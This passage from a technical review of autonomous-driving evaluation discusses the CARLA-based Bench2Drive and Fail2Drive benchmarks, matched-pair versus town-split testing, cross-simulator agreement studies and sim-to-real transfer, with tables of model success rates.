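Jia and colleagues had good reason to have every team use the same training data. When each team collects its own, a better score may come from the data rather than the model. Nguyen and colleagues later measured how large this effect can be. They changed the programmed driver that produces the training examples so that it no longer reacted to cars hidden from the model's camera and left more room where speeds were hard to judge. They then retrained an existing TransFuser model on the new examples without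 changing its design. Its driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the programmed driver drove no better than before.

Not all teams still train on the shared data. Ling and colleagues compare 19 models on Bench2Drive, and the six with the highest success rates all learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver. The shared data comes from a different driver, Think2Drive.

Reusing scenarios also lets researchers score each skill separately. Jia and colleagues group the scenarios into merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Ling and colleagues' model succeeds in 93% of emergency-braking routes but only 50% of those that require giving way, a weakness not visible in its overall score of 90.6. The 50% figure is imprecise, however, because only ten routes, from two types of scenario, involve giving way. The 95% confidence interval for 5 successes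 in 10 is 24% to 76%.

The short routes also make the driving score more stable, because they give a model fewer chances to incur penalties, which are multiplied together. Jia and colleagues give the example of three drives that each cover 90% of a route. The drive that runs no red lights scores 90, the one that runs one scores 63, and the one that runs two scores 44.1.

Unfamiliar scenarios were also less necessary in 2024, because the best model failed more than two thirds of the familiar ones and a harder test would have produced mostly zeros. The best driving score is now within a point of the programmed driver's, so that argument is much weaker.

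### One hundred matched pairs

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes in Town13. The routes in each pair share the same place and traffic and differ in one thing. Gerstenecker and colleagues spread the routes across the map and kept their overlap with the official validation routes small. They ban training on the new scenarios but allow models pretrained on internet images or real driving, since nobody could trace everything in such a model's training data.

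There are 17 new classes of scenario in four categories:

| Category | What the model should do | New scenarios | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Act in a way that training rarely showed | A fully blocked road, a wall across the road, pedestrians walking in the lane, a pedestrian crossing beside roadworks | 53.6% |
| Appearance, steering | Drive round an altered obstacle | Badly parked cars, roadworks with parts missing or replaced, unfamiliar objects | 33.6% |
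| Appearance, braking | Slow down for an altered cause | Animals, obscured stop signs, a car braking without brake lights, an ordinary car taking right of way, a pedestrian stepping out from behind an unfamiliar object | 7.2% |
| Robustness | Carry on as normal | Roadworks beside the road or in the opposite lane, crowds on the pavement, printed pictures, objects that leave enough room | 4.4% |

The last column refers to the harmonic mean of driving score D and success rate S,

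2DS / (D + S),

which is low if either of them is low. It averages the losses of the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models with three evaluation seeds each. Their success rates were:

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
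| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Programmed driver | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

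The average relative fall in success rate over the seven learned models is 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. The average relative fall in driving score is only 8.6%, because a collision removes part of the driving score but makes the whole drive count as a failure in the success rate.

The programmed driver's 95.3% shows that almost all the changed routes can be driven. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules for the new scenarios, so it wasn't facing anything unfamiliar. It also received exact data, so its success doesn't prove that a camera supplies enough information on every route.

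A programmed driver's failure would be weaker evidence about whether a route is passable than its success. In a later experiment by Bulat and colleagues, a similar programmed driver hit a vending machine at the edge of the lane in all 36 runs, even though the free corridor was always at least 2.32 m wide and the car only 1.84 m. Anyone who used that driver to check whether the routes were passable would have wrongly rejected them all.

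The weaker models are less informative about generalisation. UniAD's combined score on obstacles it had to steer round rose from about 7 to 13 when the obstacles became unfamiliar, but it could hardly handle the familiar ones, so the rise does not show that it generalises well. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore base their detailed analysis on the top four models in the table.

Some changes did not hurt the four models. They usually still braked for a deer or a zebra, though they had more trouble with more compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. Three of them stopped at altered stop signs as reliably as before. The fourth, SimLingo, recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises, so its stop-sign infractions rose from 6% of drives to 33%.

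### Blocked roads and painted walls

When lorries, vans or hay bales block the whole road, a model has to wait until they disappear. TransFuser++ lost 26.7% of its combined score in this situation, the smallest loss of the four. In one of its failed drives, it detected the vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed.

The training data helps explain this. Every obstacle in it can be driven round, so the models have many examples of doing that and none of waiting for an obstacle to disappear. Even a network that detects the lorry perfectly may have learned no response except to carry on.

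In the wall scenario, Gerstenecker and colleagues placed a large wall across the road on five routes, and on four of them the wall showed a photograph of a road. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the road in the photograph and identified a car in the picture.

The photographs can't be the only reason for the failures, because the models also failed at the one wall that showed bricks. SimLingo tried to avoid it by changing lanes and crashed. TransFuser++ has LiDAR, which works regardless of what is printed on a wall, but it didn't brake for any of the five walls.

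Pedestrians walking along the lane also caused failures. A model should follow them at a safe distance, as it would a slow car. SimLingo slowed down but still crashed in 87% of these drives. The model also describes what it is doing, and its descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that didn't exist. It seems not to have learned a category for pedestrians it has to follow.

As with the blocked roads, part of the drop at walls occurs because having to wait makes the task harder. The 17 classes also average only about six pairs each. A fall from 100 to zero is clear even on five routes, but smaller differences between classes could be due to chance.

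### Exact positions did not prevent the failures

PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the learned models on familiar routes and the largest relative fall on changed ones. It doesn't use a camera, so the colour of a hay bale or a photograph of a road can't cause its errors. On fully blocked roads it lost 69.5% of its combined score, more than any other model.

Much of what goes wrong must therefore happen after perception. Gerstenecker and colleagues had earlier edited this model's input and found that it planned its path around traffic cones. Fail2Drive confirms this in closed-loop tests. The model's combined score fell from 100 to zero when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign was left. The model also made a wide detour around a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a roadworks scenario would put a cone.

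The other models had similar weaknesses. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when the main warning sign was missing, though it already did badly with the sign in place.

Perception still matters for models with cameras. *AutoAgent0* supervises an existing driving model with the path checker and recovery policy described in the previous section. With this supervisor, the camera-based model SparseDriveV2 completed 83.4% of Fail2Drive's routes, averaged over familiar and changed ones. The rate rose to 90.3% when the supervisor received exact simulator data about the scene. So better perception would prevent some failures, but the PlanT 2.0 results show that it wouldn't be enough by itself.

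### Matched pairs and town splits

A matched pair makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Write S(x, s) for a model's success rate in location x, including its traffic, with scenario s. The gap for one pair is

S(x, familiar) − S(x, changed).

A sharp bend at x lowers both terms, so most of its effect cancels out. In a town split, x also changes, so the gap doesn't show which of the new town's many differences caused the failures.

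But a town split can reveal problems that nobody expected. Dosovitskiy and colleagues didn't need to suspect that a network might depend on the look of particular streets, because changing the town also changed the streets. A matched pair tests only a change that someone thought of. Fail2Drive includes crocodiles in the street and photographs of roads, but it doesn't test unfamiliar road surfaces or junction shapes.

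The choice of changes also affects the average. If gₖ is the relative loss in category k and wₖ the share of the benchmark in that category, the overall loss is roughly

Σ wₖ gₖ.

Weighting the four losses in the table above equally gives an average loss of 24.7%. With the same models, a benchmark with only behaviour and steering scenarios would give 43.6%, and one with only braking and robustness scenarios would give 5.8%. The 22.8% fall in success rate is therefore specific to this mix of scenarios and can't be used to estimate how often models fail in unfamiliar situations generally.

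A town split has a similar problem, since the performance gap between training and test towns depends on which town the experimenter picks. But CARLA's developers built most of the towns without a particular model's weaknesses in mind, while Gerstenecker and colleagues already knew some of the weaknesses when they designed their scenarios. Their benchmark is therefore good at exposing faults but likely to overstate how common they are.

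A team could combine the two designs by training one version of a model with data from Town13 and another without it, and running both on the matched pairs. It could then measure the effect of a new place, the effect of a new scenario and any interaction between them. The version without Town13 would need equally varied replacement data.

### Later results on Fail2Drive

Newer models drive much better on the changed routes, but most still lose about as large a share of their success rate. Ling and colleagues list these results:

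| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 | 21.1% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 | 24.3% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 14.6 | 17.6% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 13.0 | 17.2% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 25.0 | 29.8% |

The average relative fall of these five is 22.0%, compared with 22.8% for the original seven. Models that drive better in familiar scenarios usually drive better in unfamiliar ones too, but progress has barely reduced the share of their performance that they lose when the scenario changes.

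BLUE builds on SimLingo, which writes a short text about the scene before it acts. Ling and colleagues found that this text improved driving on 14.5% of Bench2Drive's routes and made it worse on 23.6%. They added a small network that decides, for each camera image, whether SimLingo should write the text or drive without it. On Fail2Drive, this raised the success rate by 4.7 points on familiar routes and 4.0 on changed ones, so the gap between the two grew from 24.3 points to 25.0.

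*RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a different pattern. Its model drove about as well as SimLingo on the familiar routes, but its success rate on the changed ones was about 11 points higher. On fully blocked roads it slowed down and stopped, while SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. The RoG-DAgger model was trained partly on moments from its own drives, recorded shortly before another driver had to take over. The researchers suspect that these moments taught it to slow down whenever something blocks its path. That would fit the explanation that recordings of successful driving contain too few examples of stopping.

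A high score on Bench2Drive does not reliably predict performance on the changed routes in Fail2Drive. BLUE scored 90.6 on Bench2Drive and BevAD scored 88.1, but BevAD completed almost 10 percentage points more of the changed routes. PlanT 2.0 had the highest Bench2Drive score of the three, 92.4, but did worst on the changed routes.

BridgeDrive, the best model in the table, lacks the basic skill of stopping when a gap is too narrow. Bulat and colleagues narrowed the gap between two parked cars from 3.64 m to zero and tested each model three times at each of 12 widths. BridgeDrive never stopped, even when the road was completely closed, and it pushed one of the parked cars as far as 55 m. TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs at the four widths that were too narrow, but it also failed to continue in 8 of its 24 runs at widths it could have passed.

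The driving score can reward the wrong choice here. In one run with the road closed, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive pushed through under the same settings and scored 54.5. Bulat and colleagues therefore propose a measure they call decision accuracy:

½ [P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked)].

A car that always stops scores 0.5, as does one that always drives on but passes cleanly wherever there is room. BridgeDrive averaged 0.26, TFv6 0.60 and the programmed driver 0.74 over the parked cars and two tests of turning left across oncoming traffic. The method also finds the width at which a model starts to fail, whereas a matched pair compares only two conditions. Both test only the changes that someone has chosen.

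The largest gains on Fail2Drive so far come from adding a supervisor to an existing model. In *AutoAgent0*, the success rates were:

| System | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% |
| SparseDriveV2 with supervisor | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| BridgeDrive with supervisor | 95.3% | 85.3% |

The driving models stayed the same, but the supervisor has its own detectors for pedestrians and obstacles, and it queries Claude Opus 5, a large general-purpose model, when the car needs a way out of a difficult situation. The comparison is therefore between a driving model and a much larger system. Querying the large model takes seconds, and a car on a real road may not have that much time.

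Simpler safeguards did worse. On a subset of 80 pairs, a monitor that slowed SparseDriveV2 down whenever the model was uncertain lowered its success rate on changed routes from 52.5% to 32.5%. A rule that braked if the car came too close to others lowered it to 45.0%. Braking prevents some crashes, but the car must start moving again to complete the route.

The researchers chose the 80 pairs to exclude routes they had used for calibration. The full supervisor reached 85.0% on the changed routes of this subset, so its advantage doesn't depend on the calibration routes. Still, Fail2Drive is public, and a team that adjusts its system after each test can gradually fit it to the 17 new classes without training on them. Gerstenecker and colleagues released tools for building more scenarios, which would allow a test with changes that no team could have prepared for.

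## Does success in one simulator carry over to another, or to real roads?

CARLA's towns have different streets and buildings, but the same program draws them, moves the cars and simulates the sensors. A model could do well in every town by relying on something the towns share. Testing it in a different simulator changes the program as well as the town.

Researchers change the simulator in two kinds of experiment. In a transfer experiment, they train a model in one simulator and test it in another. A lower score in the second suggests that the model's skill depends on the simulator it trained in. In an agreement experiment, they run the same test of the same model in two simulators and compare the results. The model may have trained in both, so if it passes in one and fails in the other, the test may be unreliable.

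### What changes with the simulator

Simulators differ most visibly in how they render images. MetaDrive, the simulator with generated maps, draws plain scenes. AWSIM uses a game engine to produce realistic ones, and NVIDIA's AlpaSim reconstructs camera images from recordings of real drives.

Simulators also differ in how they model vehicle physics. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) explains that BeamNG models a car as mass points joined by springs, so its body can bend, while Udacity's simulator treats the car as rigid. The same steering command can therefore lead to different paths. A simulator may also lack some sensors. AlpaSim, for example, supplies camera images to a driving model but no LiDAR data.

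*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Timing caused trouble in the Pro-SiVIC tests. The simulator sent data every 40 milliseconds, but the program under test missed about one message in five, so some readings arrived 80 milliseconds apart. A car at 72 km/h moves 1.6 m in that time. The researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC test 20 times and used the most common result.

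Other road users also differ between simulators. PreScan's standard pedestrian is a man who swings his arms as he runs, and Pro-SiVIC's is a woman who pumps her arms like a sprinter. Each simulator also has its own rules for simulated drivers, so a driver in one may leave a gap in traffic that a driver in another would close. None of the agreement experiments below includes other moving cars, so they don't measure the effect of these different driving rules.

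### CARLA models in three other simulators

*PCLA-Bridge* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2026) describes a tool that runs CARLA models in other simulators without changing the models. It resizes camera images, fills in missing LiDAR data with zeros and supplies a clock. A small adapter for each simulator converts coordinates and commands. AlpaSim, for example, accepts a planned path instead of steering and pedal commands, so its adapter calculates the arc the car would follow if the model held its current commands. The tool can't transfer models that need privileged information, such as PlanT 2.0.

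The researchers ran eight models in two scenes per simulator, A and B, and meant B to be harder. The table gives the distance in metres each model drove along its route in each scene.

| Model | Sensors | MetaDrive | AWSIM | AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v4 (lav) | Camera and LiDAR | 195, 197 | 40, 39 | 80, 40 |
| TransFuser v4 (aim) | Camera | 123, 43 | 22, 30 | 80, 39 |
| ThinkTwice | Camera and LiDAR | 122, 156 | 30, 107 | 66, 72 |
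| InterFuser | Camera and LiDAR | 122, 28 | 7, 86 | 40, 39 |
| TransFuser v5 | Camera and LiDAR | 116, 117 | 163, 24 | 13, 42 |
| SimLingo | Camera | 130, 73 | 0, 11 | 80, 39 |
| LBC | Camera | 85, 85 | 18, 0 | 39, 40 |
| NEAT | Camera | 42, 18 | 0, 9 | 26, 38 |

In CARLA, SimLingo completed 79% of Fail2Drive's familiar routes, which average 219 m, but it covered only 0 and 11 m in AWSIM. The roads are different, but SimLingo barely moved in AWSIM, so most of its driving skill clearly did not carry over.

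The table doesn't show how large the loss was for the other models, because it has no CARLA scores for comparable scenes. Without the route lengths, we also can't tell whether 80 m is a complete drive or an early failure. In scene B of AlpaSim, seven of the eight models drove between 38 and 42 m, which suggests that they met the same obstacle or difficult bend, or reached the end of the route.

Rankings also changed between simulators. TransFuser v5 drove the farthest in scene A of AWSIM but the shortest distance in scene A of AlpaSim. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues attribute such differences to how well each model transfers, because all eight models ranked highly in CARLA. But the models date from about 2019 to 2025 and also differ in ordinary driving skill.

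The adapter could also cause failures. While connecting AlpaSim, the researchers found a sign error that made the car's reported position inconsistent with its simulated GPS signal. They corrected it, but a similar undetected error would look like a failure of the model.

They also replayed recordings from nuScenes, a collection of drives on real streets. A model trained in CARLA steered left at a left turn but applied almost no throttle, so in a closed-loop test it might never have reached the turn.

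### The same pedestrian in two simulators

Borg and colleagues tested an industrial system that warns a driver about pedestrians but does not brake. In each test, a car drove along a straight, empty road while one pedestrian crossed from the right. The tests varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates.

The researchers used a search algorithm to look for dangerous combinations of these numbers in each simulator. They called a test unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system failed to detect them. The search produced 400 tests in each simulator, of which 229 were unsafe in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator.

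| Simulator where the search took place | Unsafe there | Of these, also unsafe in the other | Safe there | Of these, unsafe in the other | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 171 | 38 | 189 of 400 (47%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 164 | 0 | 24 of 400 (6%) |

A test's result in PreScan was a weak predictor of its result in Pro-SiVIC, even though the two simulators had similar totals (229 and 236). Tests that were unsafe in PreScan were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC 34% of the time, compared with 22% for tests that were safe in PreScan.

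The disagreement came more from how the car and pedestrian moved than from whether the system detected the pedestrian. Of the 151 tests that changed from unsafe to safe, 106 changed because the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45, they still came close, but the system detected the pedestrian.

The choice of tests may exaggerate the disagreement. The search kept the cases that were most dangerous in one simulator, and small differences in movement tend to make such cases milder. But this applies in both directions, so it doesn't explain why only 6% of verdicts changed in the other.

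The apparent causes of failure also differed between the simulators. In PreScan, the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h in most unsafe tests. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed separated most of the unsafe tests from the safe ones. The only consistent finding was that the system failed in every test at 72 km/h or more. An engineer with access to only one simulator might therefore have tried to fix the wrong weakness.

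### Failures that recur in a third simulator

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) found similar disagreement between simulators for lane keeping. It used BeamNG, Udacity's simulator and the simulator for Donkey Car, a kit for building small self-driving cars. All three showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, and the driving models had trained on data from all three. Yet a model stayed in its lane on one 70 m road with three bends in Udacity's simulator and left it in the other two.

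The researchers searched for roads on which the models failed, then ran a sample of those roads five times each in every simulator the search had not used. A failure counted as confirmed only if it happened every time.

| Search method | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| One simulator | 47% |
| Two separate searches, with the results combined afterwards | 65% |
| Two simulators together throughout the search | 70% |

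The 47% for single-simulator searches and the 70% for paired searches are not directly comparable, because failures found in one simulator had to recur in two others, while failures found in a pair had to recur in only one. If 69% of failures recurred in each additional simulator, independently of the others, 48% (0.69²) would recur in two, so the stricter test could explain almost all of the difference. Searching in pairs still gives an engineer a list with fewer failures that occur in only some simulators.

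Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect of the model. But the failure could come from an unrealistic feature that the simulators share, and a failure that appears in only one simulator could also happen on a real road.

### Two simulators as a guide to a digital twin

Biagiola and colleagues had earlier tested whether BeamNG and Udacity's simulator predict failures better together than separately. The failures came from a digital twin, a software replica of a 1:16-scale Donkey Car, rather than from a physical car.

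The researchers grouped roads by number of bends and sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates in the two simulators. If a model fails on 60% of a group's roads in BeamNG and 50% in Udacity's simulator, the combined rate is 30%. If it always fails in one and never in the other, the combined rate is zero, so the method discards those failures.

They tested two versions of each of three lane-keeping networks, one using ordinary simulator images and the other using images that another network had altered to look like photographs. The table shows how closely the failure rates correlated with those on the digital twin.

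| Network | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Dave-2 | Altered | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Chauffeur | Altered | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Epoch | Altered | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of six cases, but only by 0.01 or less in two of them. In the last row it did worse than either simulator alone. When the researchers used the car's largest distance from the lane centre instead of its failure rate, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the combination in all six cases.

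Combining the two simulators mainly protects testers against choosing the worse one. A tester without a digital twin can't know whether BeamNG or Udacity's simulator is the better guide, and the combination usually beat the worse of the two.

The claim that results from this digital twin carry over to the physical car rests on earlier work, in which three models produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles on both. That is weak evidence about failures because, as with steering errors in open-loop tests, the order of the angles also matters, which a distribution does not show.

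### From an unseen town to a real truck

*Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018) comes closer to linking a town split with real driving. Müller, Koltun and colleagues trained several models in CARLA's Town 1 and tested the same designs in unseen Town 2 and on a real one-fifth-scale truck.

Their main model had three parts:

1. A network divides the camera image into road and everything else.
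2. A driving network receives this simplified image and a turn command, and chooses the directions of two points, 5 m and 20 m ahead.
3. A standard feedback controller steers towards the nearer point and keeps the speed at its target.

The simplified image hides textures and weather from the driving network. With target points, the network doesn't need to learn how a particular vehicle responds to its controls, because each vehicle has its own controller. The driving network trained on 28 hours of automated driving without other traffic. Its input during training was the image network's actual output, including mistakes, rather than the simulator's perfect labels.

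In Town 2, a network that turned camera images directly into steering and throttle commands succeeded about a quarter as often as in Town 1. A network that turned images into target points succeeded roughly twice as often as the first network in Town 2. Neither completed any drives in new weather. The three-part model did better than both in Town 2 and still worked in new weather.

On the truck, each model attempted 11 drives of 10 to 50 m along real streets. The best model that received camera images directly completed three drives (27%). The three-part model completed nine (82%), and all 11 after training with data augmentation.

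The broad ranking was therefore the same in the unseen town and on the real streets, but the versions of the image-to-points network ranked differently. In simulation, augmentation improved the network in both towns, and training in varied weather let it complete some drives in new weather. On the truck, the plain version did better than both improved ones. Müller and colleagues suggest that chance played a part, and that some of the real weather resembled the sunshine in the training data. With 11 drives, the 95% interval around 27% runs from 10% to 57%.

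The image networks show more clearly that simulated scores can mislead. The researchers trained six versions on different data and measured how well the predicted road matched the true road, with 100 as a perfect match. The version trained in simulation ranked first on simulated images (97.5) and last on real photographs (56.7). The version trained on Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs, scored 92.2 on simulated images and 87.4 on real ones, and the researchers used it. A developer who looked only at the simulated scores would have given the truck the network that scored worst on real photographs, although that test used only 36 photographs.

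The best model also drove three longer routes, 2.8 km in all, while a person sent turn commands. It missed 4 of 23 turns at the first attempt and none at the second. It needed help once, when it got stuck with two wheels on a kerb. The model could not recognise traffic lights, lane markings or moving obstacles, so these drives tested only part of city driving.

### Separating the camera from the car

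If a model fails on a real vehicle, the cause may be that the images differ from the simulator's or that the vehicle moves differently. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) changed these two factors one at a time, using a small Donkey Car and its digital twin.

| Test | What the model's sensors record | Which car moves |
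|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated scene | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated scene | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real scene with simulated obstacles added | Real |
| Real world | Real scene | Real |

In the second and third tests, tracking cameras measure the real car's position and send it to the simulator, which draws the matching view. A difference in results between the first and second tests must come mainly from the car's movement, and a difference between the second and fourth must come mainly from the sensor data.

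The sensor data affected the model's behaviour more than the car's movement did. Mixed reality reproduced real behaviour best, while pure simulation underestimated how much real drives vary. These results come from a small, slow car driven indoors. Tyres and brakes may matter more for a full-size car at speed.

Lambertenghi and colleagues set up one of their three test layouts in a second room, with an unfamiliar background, narrower lane markings and a different floor colour. This resembles a small-scale version of testing in an unseen town, but they used the room to compare the testing methods in new surroundings. They did not examine whether a model's score in an unseen simulated place predicts its score in an unseen real one.

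*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also tests models both in CARLA's towns and on a small real vehicle, because simulated images and physics may bias results. However, the vehicle runs a separately trained model that uses only a camera, while the model in CARLA also uses LiDAR. The results therefore don't show whether one model's performance in a simulated town carries over to a real road.

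There is little evidence on whether success in CARLA carries over to other simulators or real roads. In their review of reinforcement learning, Delavari and colleagues conclude that most models trained in CARLA have not been tested outside it.

A direct answer would require scoring a group of models both in an unseen simulated town and on unfamiliar real streets. Ten models would give only a rough estimate of how the two scores correlate, because a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.95.

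### A cheap early filter

Testing in unseen simulated towns can be useful even if scores don't carry over exactly. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and a model that drives badly when the house fronts change will probably have trouble on real streets, where the light, the camera and the other drivers change too. Gerstenecker and colleagues defend simulated stress tests as a necessary step in measuring progress but do not claim that Fail2Drive results transfer directly to real deployment.

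Success in an unfamiliar CARLA town is limited evidence that a model will drive well in another simulator or on real roads, because CARLA's towns share objects, physics and scripted drivers. A model that relies on how those drivers brake, or on how the simulated tyres grip, could pass in every town and fail outside CARLA.

Failure in simulation can also be misleading. In tests by Müller and colleagues, the image network that worked best on real photographs was not the best in simulation, so a strict cut-off based on simulated scores could have excluded it.

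Suppose 20 of 100 models would drive well on real roads, and 90% of these and 40% of the others pass a test in a simulated town. Fifty models pass, of which 18 are good. Testing only those 50 on real roads halves the number of road tests but misses two good models, and 32 of the 50 would still drive badly.
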